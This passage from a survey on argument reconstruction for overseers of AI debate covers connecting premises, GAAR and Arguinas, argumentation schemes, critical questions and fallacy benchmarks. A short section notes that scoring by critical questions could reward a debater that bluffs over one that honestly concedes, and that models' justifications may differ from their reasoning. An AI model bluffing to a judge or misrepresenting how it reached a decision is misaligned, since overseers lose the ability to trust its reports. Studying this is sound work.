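If both premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The same move works for any premises P₁ to Pₙ and any conclusion C, because C always follows from P₁, …, Pₙ together with "if P₁ and … and Pₙ, then C". Pastor and Oostdijk trace this objection to the philosophers Trudy Govier and David Hitchcock. The whole dispute is now about the added sentence, which is often called a connecting premise. Anyone who doubted that the moon had anything to do with the patch will doubt this premise for the same reason.

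Adding the connecting premise also changes how objections appear on a map. An objector cannot deny the inference of a valid argument, so every undercut has to become an attack on a premise. The payment module objection would then attack "If the patch passed all 400 tests, it is safe to deploy". A judge loses nothing as long as the map shows this premise and the judge recognizes that it still needs support. But a judge may mistake the word "valid" for approval of the argument.

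Pastor and Oostdijk still require validity, but only as a check that no step is missing. They also require the supplied material to fit a recognised pattern of reasoning. In one tweet they analyse, the writer argues that the vaccine's ability to prevent infection was unproven because Deborah Birx, a former White House COVID-19 coordinator, says so. Adding the premise that if Birx says so, it is true would be enough to make the argument valid. The pattern of relying on someone's knowledge also requires the premise that Birx is in a position to know about vaccines, which a reader can check.

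### Choosing between two premises

Early work on language models avoided the problem of many right answers by having systems choose between candidate premises. In the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, which Habernal and colleagues built from comments on *New York Times* debates, a system receives a claim, a reason and two candidate premises. One premise makes the reason support the claim, and the other would make it support the opposite claim.

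Crowd workers wrote the candidate premises by starting from the opposite of the original claim. For example, one commenter had argued that declawing cats should be illegal because they need their claws for defence and instinct. The workers first looked for a premise that would make the same reason support the opposite claim, such as "most house cats don't face enemies". They then changed the sentence as little as possible to fit the original claim, which gave "most house cats face enemies". Stating this premise also exposes a weakness in the argument, because readers can now question whether most house cats do face enemies.

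The finished dataset had 1,970 items. People got 79.8% right on average, and those with extensive training in reasoning got 90.9%. The researchers' best system got 56.0%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

By 2019 the language model BERT had reached 77% accuracy, just below untrained people. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, found that it had done so without following the arguments. Turning a premise into its opposite often means adding or removing a "not", and the correct premises contained the word more often. In 64% of the items, only one candidate contained "not", and choosing that candidate was right 61% of the time. Other common words also helped predict the answer. When BERT saw only the two candidates, without the claim or the reason, its best run still reached 71% accuracy.

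Niven and Kao then added a copy of each item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, so that every word appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. BERT's best run fell to 53%, and its average was 50%. BERT is small by today's standards, so we can infer little from its failure about what current models can do. But it does show that a high score on the original test, which researchers still use, is weak evidence of understanding.

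### Writing the premises: the GAAR engine

Choosing one of two premises is also much easier than writing one. In March 2026, Ryu and colleagues published the GAAR (generalized automatic argument reconstruction) engine, which writes all the premises of an argument, stated and unstated. They used it to produce Arguinas, a dataset of 3,175 reconstructions in which about 41% of premises were unstated.

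Their worked example is a short argument about abortion. Its author says that we allow contraception, that abortion likewise prevents the development of a potential human being, and that the morning-after pill is closer still. If we allow these measures, the author concludes, we should also allow abortion. GAAR handles it as follows:

1. *Fallacy detection.* A language model looks for fallacies before anything else, because an argument whose logical form is faulty should stay invalid in the reconstruction. Here the model reports a false equivalence, which is not a fault of form, so the engine aims for a valid reconstruction.
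2. *Drafting.* The model writes six premises and a conclusion. It marks two premises as unstated, including one that treats preventing the development of a potential human being as the property that decides whether a practice is permissible.
3. *Translation.* The model turns each sentence into a logical formula. The premise just mentioned becomes ∀x (P(x) → M(x)), which means that anything that prevents such development has the morally relevant property.
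4. *Solver check and pruning.* A program called a solver tests whether all the premises could be true while the conclusion is false. If they could, the argument is invalid and goes back to step 2. If not, the solver removes any premise that no proof of the conclusion uses. Here it removes the one about the morning-after pill.
5. *Translation back.* The model rewrites the formulas as English sentences.
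6. *Faithfulness check.* A model compares the result with the original text and asks whether it is accurate, complete and free of unnecessary premises. It rejects this draft because the general premise would also cover abstinence, which the author did not have in mind, and because the conclusion says that we allow abortion, not that we should.

The second draft mentions only contraception and abortion, and it passes.

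The corrected unstated premise is that if contraception and abortion are relevantly similar, and we allow contraception, then we should allow abortion. This is close to a bare connecting premise. A critic could have tested the more general version against other cases, such as forced sterilisation, which also prevents the development of potential human beings and which hardly anyone would allow. The narrow version is safer to attribute to the author but gives a judge fewer ways to test the argument.

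Pruning can also remove details that strengthen an argument. The author mentioned the morning-after pill because it makes the analogy closer, and a reader might accept the argument for the pill but not for later abortions. A solver cannot detect this kind of support because it only checks whether a proof needs a premise.

### What GAAR fixed, and what it can still get wrong

Ryu and colleagues built GAAR because their earlier engine, AAR, was designed for reviews of AI papers and had problems with other arguments. When they used GPT-5.2 to check AAR's output on a broader set of arguments, 44.2% of reconstructions were found to have misrepresented premises, 20.0% missing premises and 48.3% unnecessary ones. A typical misrepresentation turned a claim about one medicine into a claim about all medicines. AAR also recast 80.6% of inductive arguments, which generalise from particular cases, as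 deductive ones, whose premises are meant to guarantee the conclusion.

Yet every one of AAR's reconstructions was valid. The comparison with GAAR and with ordinary prompting shows how little validity has to do with faithfulness. In the table, the last column gives the share of comparisons in which a model judge found the reconstruction more faithful than GAAR's, leaving out ties:

| Method | Valid | Preferred to GAAR for faithfulness |
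|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, prompted | 39.2% | 32.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompted | 40.8% | 26.4% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted, no reasoning | 51.7% | 46.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted, no reasoning | 59.2% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted, with reasoning | 60.8% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.2, prompted, maximum reasoning | 80.8% | 48.8% |
| AAR | 100% | 21.4% |
| GAAR | 100% | – |

GAAR scores 100% on validity because its engine keeps sending invalid drafts back until the solver accepts one. The score therefore shows that the loop finishes, but it doesn't measure how well the model reasons. Arguments with a faulty logical form skip the solver, so the score presumably excludes them.

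On faithfulness, GAAR and the best prompted model are nearly tied. GAAR ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, and its solver and feedback gave it a 55% to 45% advantage over prompting the same model. Changing the model may matter more. In a small test on 15% of the held-out arguments, GAAR on GPT-5.2 received ratings that imply it would beat GAAR on Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 71% of the time, at roughly four times the cost. Stronger models released since then would probably do better.

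These win rates don't measure how often a reconstruction is faithful. GAAR and GPT-5.2 would tie whether both distorted half of all arguments or neither distorted any. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both the judge and the model inside GAAR, though a human expert agreed with 89.2% of a sample of 120 of its decisions. Ryu and colleagues also report a combined score in which a valid reconstruction automatically beats an invalid one. GAAR's lead is much larger on that score, with GPT-5.2 winning only 33.3% of comparisons, but the score rewards validity, which a connecting premise can always provide.

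The two model judges also have conflicting instructions about charity. The judge inside the engine is told to prefer the strongest sensible reading, while the judge that compares finished reconstructions is told to give no credit for fixing the author's logic. Ryu and colleagues compared the full engine with a version that has no special treatment for fallacies and so forces arguments with a faulty logical form into a valid one. The full engine won 73.6% of comparisons on those arguments, but only 56.3% on arguments without fallacies. Insisting on validity seems to do the most harm when the argument is bad, which is also when a judge most needs an accurate account of it.

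Even with that treatment, a reconstruction can mislead. One Arguinas example gives four numbered reasons against mandatory vaccination, concerning bodily autonomy, public trust, differences in individual risk, and better alternatives. GPT-5.2 had also deliberately inserted a fallacy, an appeal to Anthony Fauci's authority. The reconstruction handles the fallacy well in one respect. It includes the premise that if Fauci says people cannot be forced into medical procedures, mandatory vaccination should be rejected, which a judge can see is a poor reason.

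But the engine combines the four numbered reasons in a single connecting premise, that if all four hold, the policy should be rejected. The author offered the reasons as convergent, and the engine has linked them. If an opponent refutes any one of the four, that part of the proof fails, and only the appeal to Fauci still supports the conclusion. A judge relying on this map would think that one successful objection had defeated nearly the whole case.

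Models may leave somewhat fewer premises unstated than human writers do. In Arguinas, 37.9% of the premises behind ordinary model-written arguments were unstated, against 52.0% for entries in a 2010 debating handbook. Most of this difference probably comes from length, because the handbook entries average 84 words. For *New York Times* pieces, which are a little longer than the model-written arguments, the share was 41.7%. AI debaters would still leave more than a third of their premises for the judge to supply.

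### Testing generated premises with formal logic

In GAAR, the same model writes the premises and translates them into logic. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026), Feng and Hunter try to make the logical test more independent. DeepSeek v3.2 writes one to three short steps leading from a reason to a claim. A separate program then turns each sentence into a formula recording who does what to whom, and a solver checks whether the claim follows. The system treats two expressions as the same if their meanings are similar enough, so "a tiger is walking" can establish that a tiger is moving.

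The test used 250 arguments from the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task. The solver found that the claim followed in 27.6% of cases with no added premise and in 29.2% with the premise that crowd workers had written. With DeepSeek's premises, the figure rose to 48.0% for one step and 56.0% for three steps.

The test evidently misses most of what makes a premise adequate, since the workers' premises, which had passed several rounds of checking, raised the figure by less than two points. Its results therefore do not show that DeepSeek writes better premises than people. The test probably falls short because the system builds its formulas from "and" and "not", without any "if … then". In practice, a claim counts as following when each of its parts resembles some part of the premises. More steps give the system more to match, and DeepSeek was told to end its steps at the claim. The system did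 not simply accept everything, since its F1 for recognising helpful premises, which penalises accepting unhelpful ones, also rose from 0.21 with the workers' premises to 0.58 with three generated steps.

Their later study, *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, 2026), uses the argumentative microtexts. The system labels pairs of statements as support, attack or neither, and guessing would be right a third of the time. Its best accuracy was about 0.43 without added premises, 0.51 with one and 0.555 with four.

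However, DeepSeek had the correct label before it wrote the premises, and it wrote none for the unrelated pairs. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can write premises that fit a relation somebody has already identified. A judge reading a new debate does not have these labels, and the previous section showed that models do worst at identifying attacks.

An example from this study also shows how a more complete chain can be less faithful to the writer's argument. A writer says that landfills are bad for handling our trash because they produce a lot of odour. When DeepSeek supplies a single unstated premise, it is that odour is a negative environmental impact, which is reasonable. Its longer chain goes from odour to poor decomposition, harmful gases, air pollution, damage to human health, and finally inadequate waste management. The writer may only have meant that landfills smell,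 in which case an opponent who showed that the gases were harmless would refute DeepSeek's argument but not the writer's.

### What training on reconstructions does

Ryu and colleagues also used Arguinas, without its fallacious arguments, as training data. They fine-tuned small Qwen3 models on the reconstructions and then on each of seven other tasks, such as comparing the quality of two arguments. For the 4-billion-parameter model, five of the seven scores improved by more than chance would explain. They also tried other material in place of the reconstructions, including the argument texts alone and AAAC, an older dataset of arguments that a program had generated from logical forms. The results on three tasks were:

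| Training before the task itself | Legal arguments | Logic questions | Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2 | 74.1 | 86.5 |
| Argument texts alone | 48.6 | 78.3 | 88.3 |
| AAAC | 56.1 | 77.2 | 87.3 |
| Arguinas reconstructions | 58.5 | 79.0 | 90.8 |

Reconstruction clearly helped on the legal task, which asks whether an argument about civil procedure is correct. But most of the gain also appeared with AAAC, so that part does not depend on the quality of GAAR's premises. The test also has only 98 items. On the logic questions, reading the arguments without any reconstruction gave most of the improvement. The scores in the last column should be read with particular caution because the test has 444 items, which matches the size of the original test set rather than the larger one that Niven and Kao corrected.

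Models already trained to follow instructions benefited less consistently. Training on Arguinas raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on judging argument quality from 22.4 to 33.8, but it lowered Qwen3-4B's score on the legal task from 65.4 to 61.8.

Ryu and colleagues also tested how well the fine-tuned models reconstruct arguments. The one they trained from Qwen3-8B-Base produced valid reconstructions 95.0% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the general-purpose Qwen3-8B, a separate model that was not trained on Arguinas and was tested without reasoning. But a judge comparing the two for faithfulness preferred the general-purpose model's reconstructions in 64.0% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. That margin is hard to interpret because GAAR's own reconstructions did slightly worse against the fine-tuned model, at 60.5%, even though GAAR had easily beaten a far larger Qwen3 model. Still,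 by this measure, the fine-tuned model was no better at stating what the author meant, even though it was much better at putting arguments into valid form.

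## Identifying the kind of inference: argumentation schemes and critical questions

A connecting premise can make any argument valid, but it doesn't show where the argument is weak. Another way to make an inference explicit is to identify its kind. An *argumentation scheme* is a common pattern of defeasible reasoning, in which the premises make the conclusion reasonable to accept unless somebody finds a reason not to. Douglas Walton, Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno catalogued about sixty of these patterns in *Argumentation Schemes* (2008). Most come with *critical questions*, each about one way an argument of that kind can fail.

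*Annotating Argument Schemes* (Visser, Lawrence and colleagues, 2020) describes three groups of schemes in the catalogue. Some reason from causes, examples or goals. Others rely on or attack a source, such as an expert or popular opinion. The rest apply a rule or a definition to a case. None of them guarantees its conclusion, so a reader who uses schemes need not force an argument into valid form and can keep an undercut on the map as an undercut.

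### Argument from expert opinion

The scheme has two premises and a conclusion:

```
Premise:     E is an expert in the field that claim A belongs to.
Premise:     E says that A is true.
Conclusion:  A is true.
```

In the patch dispute, the defender relies on this scheme when pointing out that the engineer who reviewed the patch has ten years of experience. Walton, Reed and Macagno attach six critical questions to it, given here in paraphrase:

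| Critical question | Applied to the engineer | What the text says |
|---|---|---|
| *Expertise:* How credible is E as an expert? | Is this engineer a good reviewer? | Ten years of experience, which is some evidence |
| *Field:* Is E an expert in the field that A belongs to? | Does the experience include software like this? | Nothing |
| *Opinion:* What did E say that implies A? | Did the engineer approve the patch, and on what conditions? | Only that the engineer reviewed it |
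| *Trustworthiness:* Is E personally reliable? | Did the engineer help to write the patch, or face a deadline? | Nothing |
| *Consistency:* Do other experts agree? | Did another reviewer raise concerns? | Nothing |
| *Backup evidence:* Does E's claim rest on evidence? | Did the engineer read the code, or only look at the test results? | Nothing |

The text partly answers the expertise question and leaves the other five open. The opinion question leads to the missing approval that the map already showed.

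On the map, the tests and the engineer's approval support the conclusion separately, so the objection about the payment module weakens only the support from the tests. But the answer to the backup evidence question may be that the engineer approved the patch because it had passed the tests, in which case the objection weakens both.

These questions are useful to an overseer mainly because they exist before anyone has objected. A consultancy has no opponent to ask whether the engineer approved the patch, and even in a debate, both sides may overlook a fault, or neither may gain by mentioning it. In *TRACE*, a proposed format for recording the reasoning of AI agents, Chang and Chang (2026) call schemes and their questions "pre-packaged cross-examination each argument form owes". They have not yet tested whether such records improve decisions.

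A judge can use the critical questions to decide where to look, but applying them takes knowledge of the subject. The defender's other argument, that the patch passed its tests, fits the scheme *argument from sign*. One critical question for this scheme is how reliably the sign accompanies what it is supposed to indicate. The objection about the payment module is one answer to that question. A judge could have asked the question without an opponent's help, but only someone who knew that tests can skip parts of a program would have gone on to ask which modules these tests cover.

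### Two alternatives: Toulmin and Wagemans

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided arguments into six parts. Applied to the argument from the tests, they might be:

- *Claim:* The patch is safe to deploy.
- *Data:* It passed all 400 tests.
- *Warrant*, the general rule that connects the data to the claim: Patches that pass these tests are safe.
- *Backing*, the support for the warrant: Earlier patches that passed caused no trouble.
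- *Qualifier*, the strength of the claim: Presumably.
- *Rebuttal*, an exception to the warrant: Unless the tests skip something that the patch affects.

Toulmin's "rebuttal" is closer to what Pollock called an undercut, which is another reason to check how a study uses the word. Toulmin's six parts apply to any argument, so the reader doesn't have to recognise a pattern first, but does have to think of the exceptions. Critical questions can be seen as a ready-made list of exceptions for each kind of warrant, so the two approaches work well together.

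Jean Wagemans' Periodic Table of Arguments is more systematic than Walton's catalogue, which grew out of examples. It sorts every argument by three features. An argument is *first-order* if it links two simple statements, and *second-order* if, for instance, the premise is a claim about the conclusion as a whole, such as that Einstein said it. It is a *predicate* argument if the premise and conclusion have the same subject but different predicates, and a *subject* argument if they have the same predicate but different subjects. Finally, the premise and conclusion can each be a statement of fact, value or policy, which gives nine combinations and a total of 2 × 2 × 9 = 36 types.

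"The patch is safe to deploy, because it passed all 400 tests" is a first-order predicate argument that supports a value judgment with a fact. The argument from the engineer is second-order once the missing approval is added, because its premise is that someone endorsed the conclusion.

Unlike Walton's catalogue, the table is complete by design, but its types are too coarse to determine which questions a judge should ask. Visser and colleagues explain that a single type, the first-order predicate argument from one fact to another, can include arguments from sign, from cause and from effect. These have different weaknesses, so the judge would still need something like Walton's schemes to choose the questions.

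### How well people agree on the label

Visser and colleagues applied both systems to the first televised debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump in 2016. Other annotators had already marked 505 inferences in the transcript. Two people trained in argument analysis divided these between them and both labelled about a tenth, which provided the measure of agreement:

| | Walton's schemes | Wagemans' table |
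|---|---|---|
| Number of types | 60 | 36 |
| Kappa | 0.723 | 0.689 |
| Inferences that fitted no type | 14 of 505 | 85 of 505 |

This is good agreement for so many categories, but it was measured on only about fifty inferences, which the annotators did not have to find themselves. A decision tree also helped them by narrowing the choice through yes-or-no questions. Lawrence, Visser and colleagues had developed the tree because earlier collections of labelled schemes covered few types and had low agreement. In a later version of the tree, an annotator reaches *argument from popular opinion* by deciding that the argument relies on a source, that it concerns the source's opinion, that the opinion already exists, and that the source is a group of people.

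Agreement can be far lower without such training and guidance. Visser and colleagues cite a study by Elena Musi and colleagues that used a different list of schemes. Annotators in that study reached a kappa of 0.1 with minimal training, and 0.307 with more training and better guidelines.

A common objection to schemes is that they overlap. For example, Clinton said she would pay for her proposals by raising taxes on the wealthy, because it was time they paid their fair share. One annotator labelled this *practical reasoning*, which argues for an action as a means to a goal, and the other labelled it *argument from values*. Both labels seem reasonable, and the full catalogue includes a subtype called value-based practical reasoning.

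Overlap between schemes is a serious problem for anyone counting how often people use each one. It matters less to a judge, who can ask the critical questions for both schemes. A judge could fairly ask of Clinton's argument whether there is another way to reach the goal and whether the value outweighs competing values. But combining the questions makes the list longer, and a judge with limited time may miss the one that matters.

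### Models recognise the pattern better than its misuse

Visser and colleagues report that in 2011 Vanessa Feng and Graeme Hirst trained a classifier on the five most frequent schemes in one collection. It was right 63% to 91% of the time when telling one scheme from the rest, and 80% to 94% when choosing between two. Telling several schemes apart at once is harder. *Critical Questions Generation* (Calvo Figueras and Agerri, 2024) cites a 2021 study in which BERT chose among seven categories and was right only 27.5% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing.

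More recent evidence comes from research on fallacies, many of which are failed uses of a legitimate scheme. Citing a climatologist on climate change and citing a talk-show host are both arguments from authority, but only the climatologist passes the critical question about expertise. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) tests whether models can distinguish legitimate uses of a scheme from failed ones.

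They started from comments in CoCoLoFa, a dataset of news comments labelled with one of eight fallacies or "none". For each fallacious comment, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote two new arguments on the same topic. One was a sound use of the same scheme, and the other was meant to be a sound use of a different scheme. A second model filtered out failures. Three people checked 72 of the arguments that kept the original scheme and judged 93% to be sound.

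The classifiers were good at recognising the pattern. ModernBERT, a small model trained on CoCoLoFa, gave the arguments with a changed scheme their new scheme's label 85.9% of the time and the original comment's label only 0.4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.6-27B, which had no such training, also chose the new label more often than the original one, by 70 to 86 percentage points. These figures probably overstate the models' ability, because a model wrote each argument to fit a particular scheme and real arguments are messier. They also don't show how well current models would do with all sixty schemes.

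But all of these labels were names of fallacies, and most of the arguments were sound. The next table shows how often each model called a sound argument fallacious. It compares the texts that CoCoLoFa itself labels "none" with the new arguments that used a fallacy's scheme correctly:

| Model | CoCoLoFa's own "none" texts | Sound arguments with a fallacy's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, fine-tuned | 16.6% | 58.9% |
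| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% |

Existing benchmarks had not revealed this weakness because they contain almost no arguments of the second kind. Annotators found three such arguments in a sample of 183 non-fallacious texts from four benchmarks.

In the patch dispute, a model with this habit would label the engineer's review an "appeal to authority" even if the engineer had approved the patch and specialised in payment software. A correct label for the scheme therefore doesn't show that anybody has checked how well the argument uses it.

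The wording of the task accounts for part of the problem. When Singh and colleagues asked the two Claude models only whether an argument was fallacious, not which type of fallacy it was, the gap reversed. Sonnet 5 flagged the sound arguments 7.7 points less often than CoCoLoFa's own texts, and Haiku 4.5 flagged them 33.2 points less often. A list of fallacy names seems to encourage a model to pick the name that matches the pattern. None of the models in this comparison could reason before answering, which may also have hurt their performance. An overseer would probably do better to use the scheme only to select the critical questions, then have the model answer them from the text.

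### Writing critical questions

A model can also write critical questions for a particular text instead of taking them from a list. In their 2024 study, Calvo Figueras and Agerri had two small models, Llama-2-13B and Zephyr-13B, do this for 21 passages from political debates. Only 28% of the 495 questions were relevant to the passage and could weaken one of its arguments. In some of the rejected questions, the models misread the passage and challenged claims that the speaker had not made. Other questions introduced new topics or were so general that they would fit any text. Adding a definition of critical questions to the prompt raised the share of Zephyr's questions that were too general from zero to a third.

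Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, then built a larger test from 220 passages, with about 5,000 questions. The passages came from political debates, online comments and a consultation on regulations. Some questions came from Walton's templates and others from Llama-3-70B. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled each question as useful, unhelpful or invalid, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.54. A question is useful if its answer could challenge an argument in the passage. In the test, a model writes three questions for each of 34 passages, and its score is the percentage of its questions that are useful.

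In one passage, a speaker argues that money did not flow into industry because a form of capitalism was not producing sufficient surpluses. Asking what counts as a sufficient surplus, or whether something else kept the money away, is useful. Asking how the speaker defines "the developed world" is unhelpful, because the answer is unlikely to affect the argument. Asking whether the argument supports socialist policies is invalid, because it doesn't challenge anything the speaker said.

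None of the eleven models tested, all from 2024 or early 2025, did very well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average, 56.65, across three automatic scoring methods, which compare each new question with the labelled ones. The ranking is not very reliable, since each method put a different model first. The scores are also slightly too low, because a useful question that resembles none of the labelled ones gets no credit.

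Many of the questions were formulaic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly asked what evidence supported a claim, but many of these questions were useful because it chose the claims well. Half of the questions from the Qwen2.5-VL models followed one of two templates. A judge who receives a request for evidence on every point learns little about which point is weak.

*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which thirteen teams attempted the same task. After people had checked the questions that the automatic method could not match, the best system scored 67.6, the runner-up 62.7, and the better of two simple baselines 52.9. Each system was scored on only 102 questions, so first and second place differ by five questions.

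The winning team used GPT-4o twice, first to write eight questions and then to choose the best three. *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) also reports experiments with smaller models that show how hard the choice is. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote the eight candidates, 55.9% of questions selected at random were useful, compared with 59.3% of those selected by Gemma 2 9B. A perfect selector would have reached 93.5%, because the candidates nearly always included enough useful questions.

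The 2025 benchmark study found the same weakness with a different test. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two smaller models labeled questions as useful, unhelpful or invalid, their agreement with people never exceeded a kappa of 0.1. Stronger models may now do better, but an overseer who relies on a model to decide which objections deserve attention should test that ability separately.

### Does the catalogue help if it is incomplete?

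Visser and colleagues, who include Walton and Reed, describe the catalogue of schemes as work in progress. Bezou-Vrakatseli (2024), in *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI*, had to combine two existing systems and add new schemes to classify arguments in ethical debates. *Beyond Logical Forms* (2026), a study of fallacy classification, notes that the schemes cover only some fallacies and do not match them one to one.

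The lists of questions are also incomplete. In the 2024 study, only a quarter of the models' valid questions had a counterpart among Walton's questions for the same argument. About 16% were about what a term meant, a type missing from Walton's lists for those arguments. In the patch dispute, an example would be "What does the defender mean by 'safe'?"

An incomplete list of critical questions can still be useful if the overseer does not treat it as exhaustive. Only 14 of the 505 inferences in the Clinton–Trump debate fitted none of the sixty schemes, so the list will have at least some relevant questions for most ordinary arguments. The overseer is more likely to miss a flaw when the debater knows the list, because the debater could build an argument that passes every listed question but is flawed in some other way.

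The natural remedy is to combine listed questions with free ones, and Favero and colleagues have some evidence that this works. With Llama 3.1 8B writing and Gemma 2 9B choosing, they compared four ways of using the schemes in the prompt:

| Prompt | Useful questions chosen |
|---|---|
| No schemes | 57.7% |
| All relevant schemes together | 56.5% |
| A separate prompt for each scheme | 51.6% |
| Questions written with schemes and without, then pooled | 62.4% |

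Using schemes alone did not improve the results, and following them one at a time made the results worse. Pooling candidates from the two prompts worked best, perhaps because the prompts led the model to notice different faults. Pooling also provided more candidates to choose from, but this is probably not why it worked best, since extra candidates brought no improvement in another experiment.

The competition's results are similarly mixed. Three of the four best teams reported that schemes improved their systems, while two other teams tried them and left them out. One of those two found that schemes made the questions rigid.

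### Scoring a model by its answers

An overseer can also put the critical questions to the model that made the argument. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) did this in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, using nine models and 200 moral dilemmas that have no agreed answer. Each model gave a verdict and a justification. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the justification's main scheme, usually from a list of thirteen, and adapted that scheme's critical questions to the dilemma. The model being tested then answered them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged whether the answers were believable and relevant, and whether they gave enough reason for the verdict. Where possible, the researchers applied the same procedure to the reasoning each model produced before its verdict.

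The two judges agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed on any criterion, and a person decided the cases where they disagreed. Only 18.2% of the scores were failures, so the judges would agree about 70% of the time by chance, which makes the kappa roughly 0.65.

Most models defended their verdicts well. GPT-5.4 failed in 1.0% of cases, and six others failed in between 3% and 13%. The exceptions were Llama 3.3, at 50.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 54.8%. Llama often ignored the required answer format, which may partly explain its result. Almost no answers were irrelevant, and those that failed usually gave too little reason for the verdict. A model with a high score can defend its verdict, but the verdict may still be wrong.

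Henselmans and colleagues also found that the scheme in a model's justification differed from the one in its earlier reasoning in 20% to 42% of dilemmas, depending on the model. Appeals to consequences were about twice as common in the justifications as in the reasoning. This could mean that models present their decisions differently from how they reached them. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned all the labels, and most of the arguments were value-based practical reasoning, which even trained people find hard to distinguish from similar schemes. Some of the apparent shifts may therefore be inconsistent labelling.

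The failures are also open to interpretation. Defences that gave too little justification were about as long as the strongest ones, but used words such as "might" and "could" about 50% more often than the other defences. Models rarely contradicted themselves outright. More often, they narrowed their claims when questioned, and the scoring counted this as a weakness even if the narrower claim was more accurate.

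Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a justified concession from an evasive one. This would matter a lot in a dispute about facts. Suppose a judge asks whether the engineer's experience is in payment software, and the truthful answer is that little of it is. A debater who admits this weakens the case for the patch but helps the judge. Under this kind of scoring, a debater who bluffed would score higher unless the judge could check the answer.

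## Reconstructing objections and replies in an exchange

An essay writer decides which objections to mention and usually answers them immediately. In a debate, an opponent raises the objections, sometimes several speeches after the argument they concern, and they may never be answered. A reader has to work out which earlier claim each point responds to and which objections are still open. They also have to check whether each side describes the other's arguments accurately, because a speaker can refute an argument that the opponent never made.

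### What an objection can attack

In the patch dispute, a judge would have to look in a different place to settle an attack on a premise, on the conclusion or on an inference:

| Objection | What it attacks | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| "It passed only 396 of the tests." | A premise | Count the passes in the test log |
| "The patch crashed the test server this morning." | The conclusion | Look at the server's records |
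| "The tests do not cover the payment module." | The inference from the tests to safety | Find out which modules the tests run and whether the patch could affect payments |

Pollock's two terms, rebuttal and undercut, cover the second and third rows. *AKReF* (2025), a framework for turning texts into formal arguments, uses "undermining" for an attack on a premise. Other papers have no separate word for it. *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) uses "rebuttal" for attacks on both premises and conclusions, as Pirozelli and colleagues do in their wet-lawn example. The difference between attacking a premise and attacking a conclusion matters to a judge, because the objection about 396 tests removes a reason for deploying the patch, but the patch could still be safe.

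### How a judge can check the wrong thing

Suppose a judge hears "The tests do not cover the payment module" and takes it as a denial that the patch passed its tests. This is an easy mistake, since the objection is about the tests and comes straight after the claim that the patch passed them. The judge then opens the test log, sees that all 400 tests passed, and dismisses the objection as false.

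The log is accurate, but the objector never disputed the count. It would show 400 passes whether or not any test covered the payment module, so the judge has learned nothing about whether the objection is right. Yet the judge is now more confident in the patch than before the objection, and therefore less likely to find the fault if the patch does break payments.

A judge who mistakes the objection for a rebuttal will probably ask for evidence that the patch is dangerous and notice that there is none. The missing evidence gives that judge a reason to look again, which the judge who checked the log doesn't have.

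The mistake also affects how the judge interprets the next speech. The defender replies that the patch does not touch the payment module. This reply has no bearing on how many tests the patch passed, so a judge who thinks the dispute is about that number will probably ignore it. But the case for the patch now depends on whether the reply is true and whether it is enough to answer the objection.

### Rebuilding the links from dialogue alone

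*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can recover the structure of an exchange. The researchers took debates that people had mapped, removed the links, and gave models the arguments as a numbered list in their original order.

One source of debates was the play *Twelve Angry Men*, in which a jury argues over a murder case. Its three acts contain 39, 33 and 11 arguments. The other was a set of 22 short debates, mostly from DebatePedia, a website where users contributed points for and against a proposal. Three of the short debates served as worked examples in the prompts, and the other 19, which average 13 arguments each, were for testing. The annotators' agreement on the links had a kappa of 0.74 for the play and 0.70 for DebatePedia.

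One DebatePedia debate is about random breath tests for drivers. In paraphrase, its map is:

```
(1) Random breath tests deter drunk driving.
│
├─ SUPPORT: (2) A safety review says that fear of being caught matters.
│
├─ ATTACK: (3) Many countries have such tests and have seen no real fall
│  │           in drunk driving.
│  └─ SUPPORT: (4) A survey of a Maryland campaign found no deterrent effect.
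│
├─ SUPPORT: (5) Checkpoints reduced alcohol-related crashes by 20%.
│  └─ ATTACK: (6) Repeat drunk drivers are unlikely to respond to such tests.
│
└─ SUPPORT: (7) Random tests work better than the alternatives.
   └─ ATTACK: (8) Police catch most drunk drivers in other ways.
```

The models received only the eight numbered arguments. They had to identify which arguments attacked or supported which, and then rank all eight from strongest to weakest. A predicted link counted as correct only if it joined the right two arguments and had the right label. The answer key for the ranking came from a formula that raises an argument's score for its supporters and lowers it for its attackers. A correlation of 1 means the model's ranking matched the formula's, and 0 means the two were unrelated.

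The four main models all date from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B. Their average scores, when the prompt told them to reason step by step and write out the links first, were:

| Worked examples in the prompt | Links, DebatePedia (F1) | Links, play (F1) | Ranking, DebatePedia (correlation) | Ranking, play (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
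| One | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
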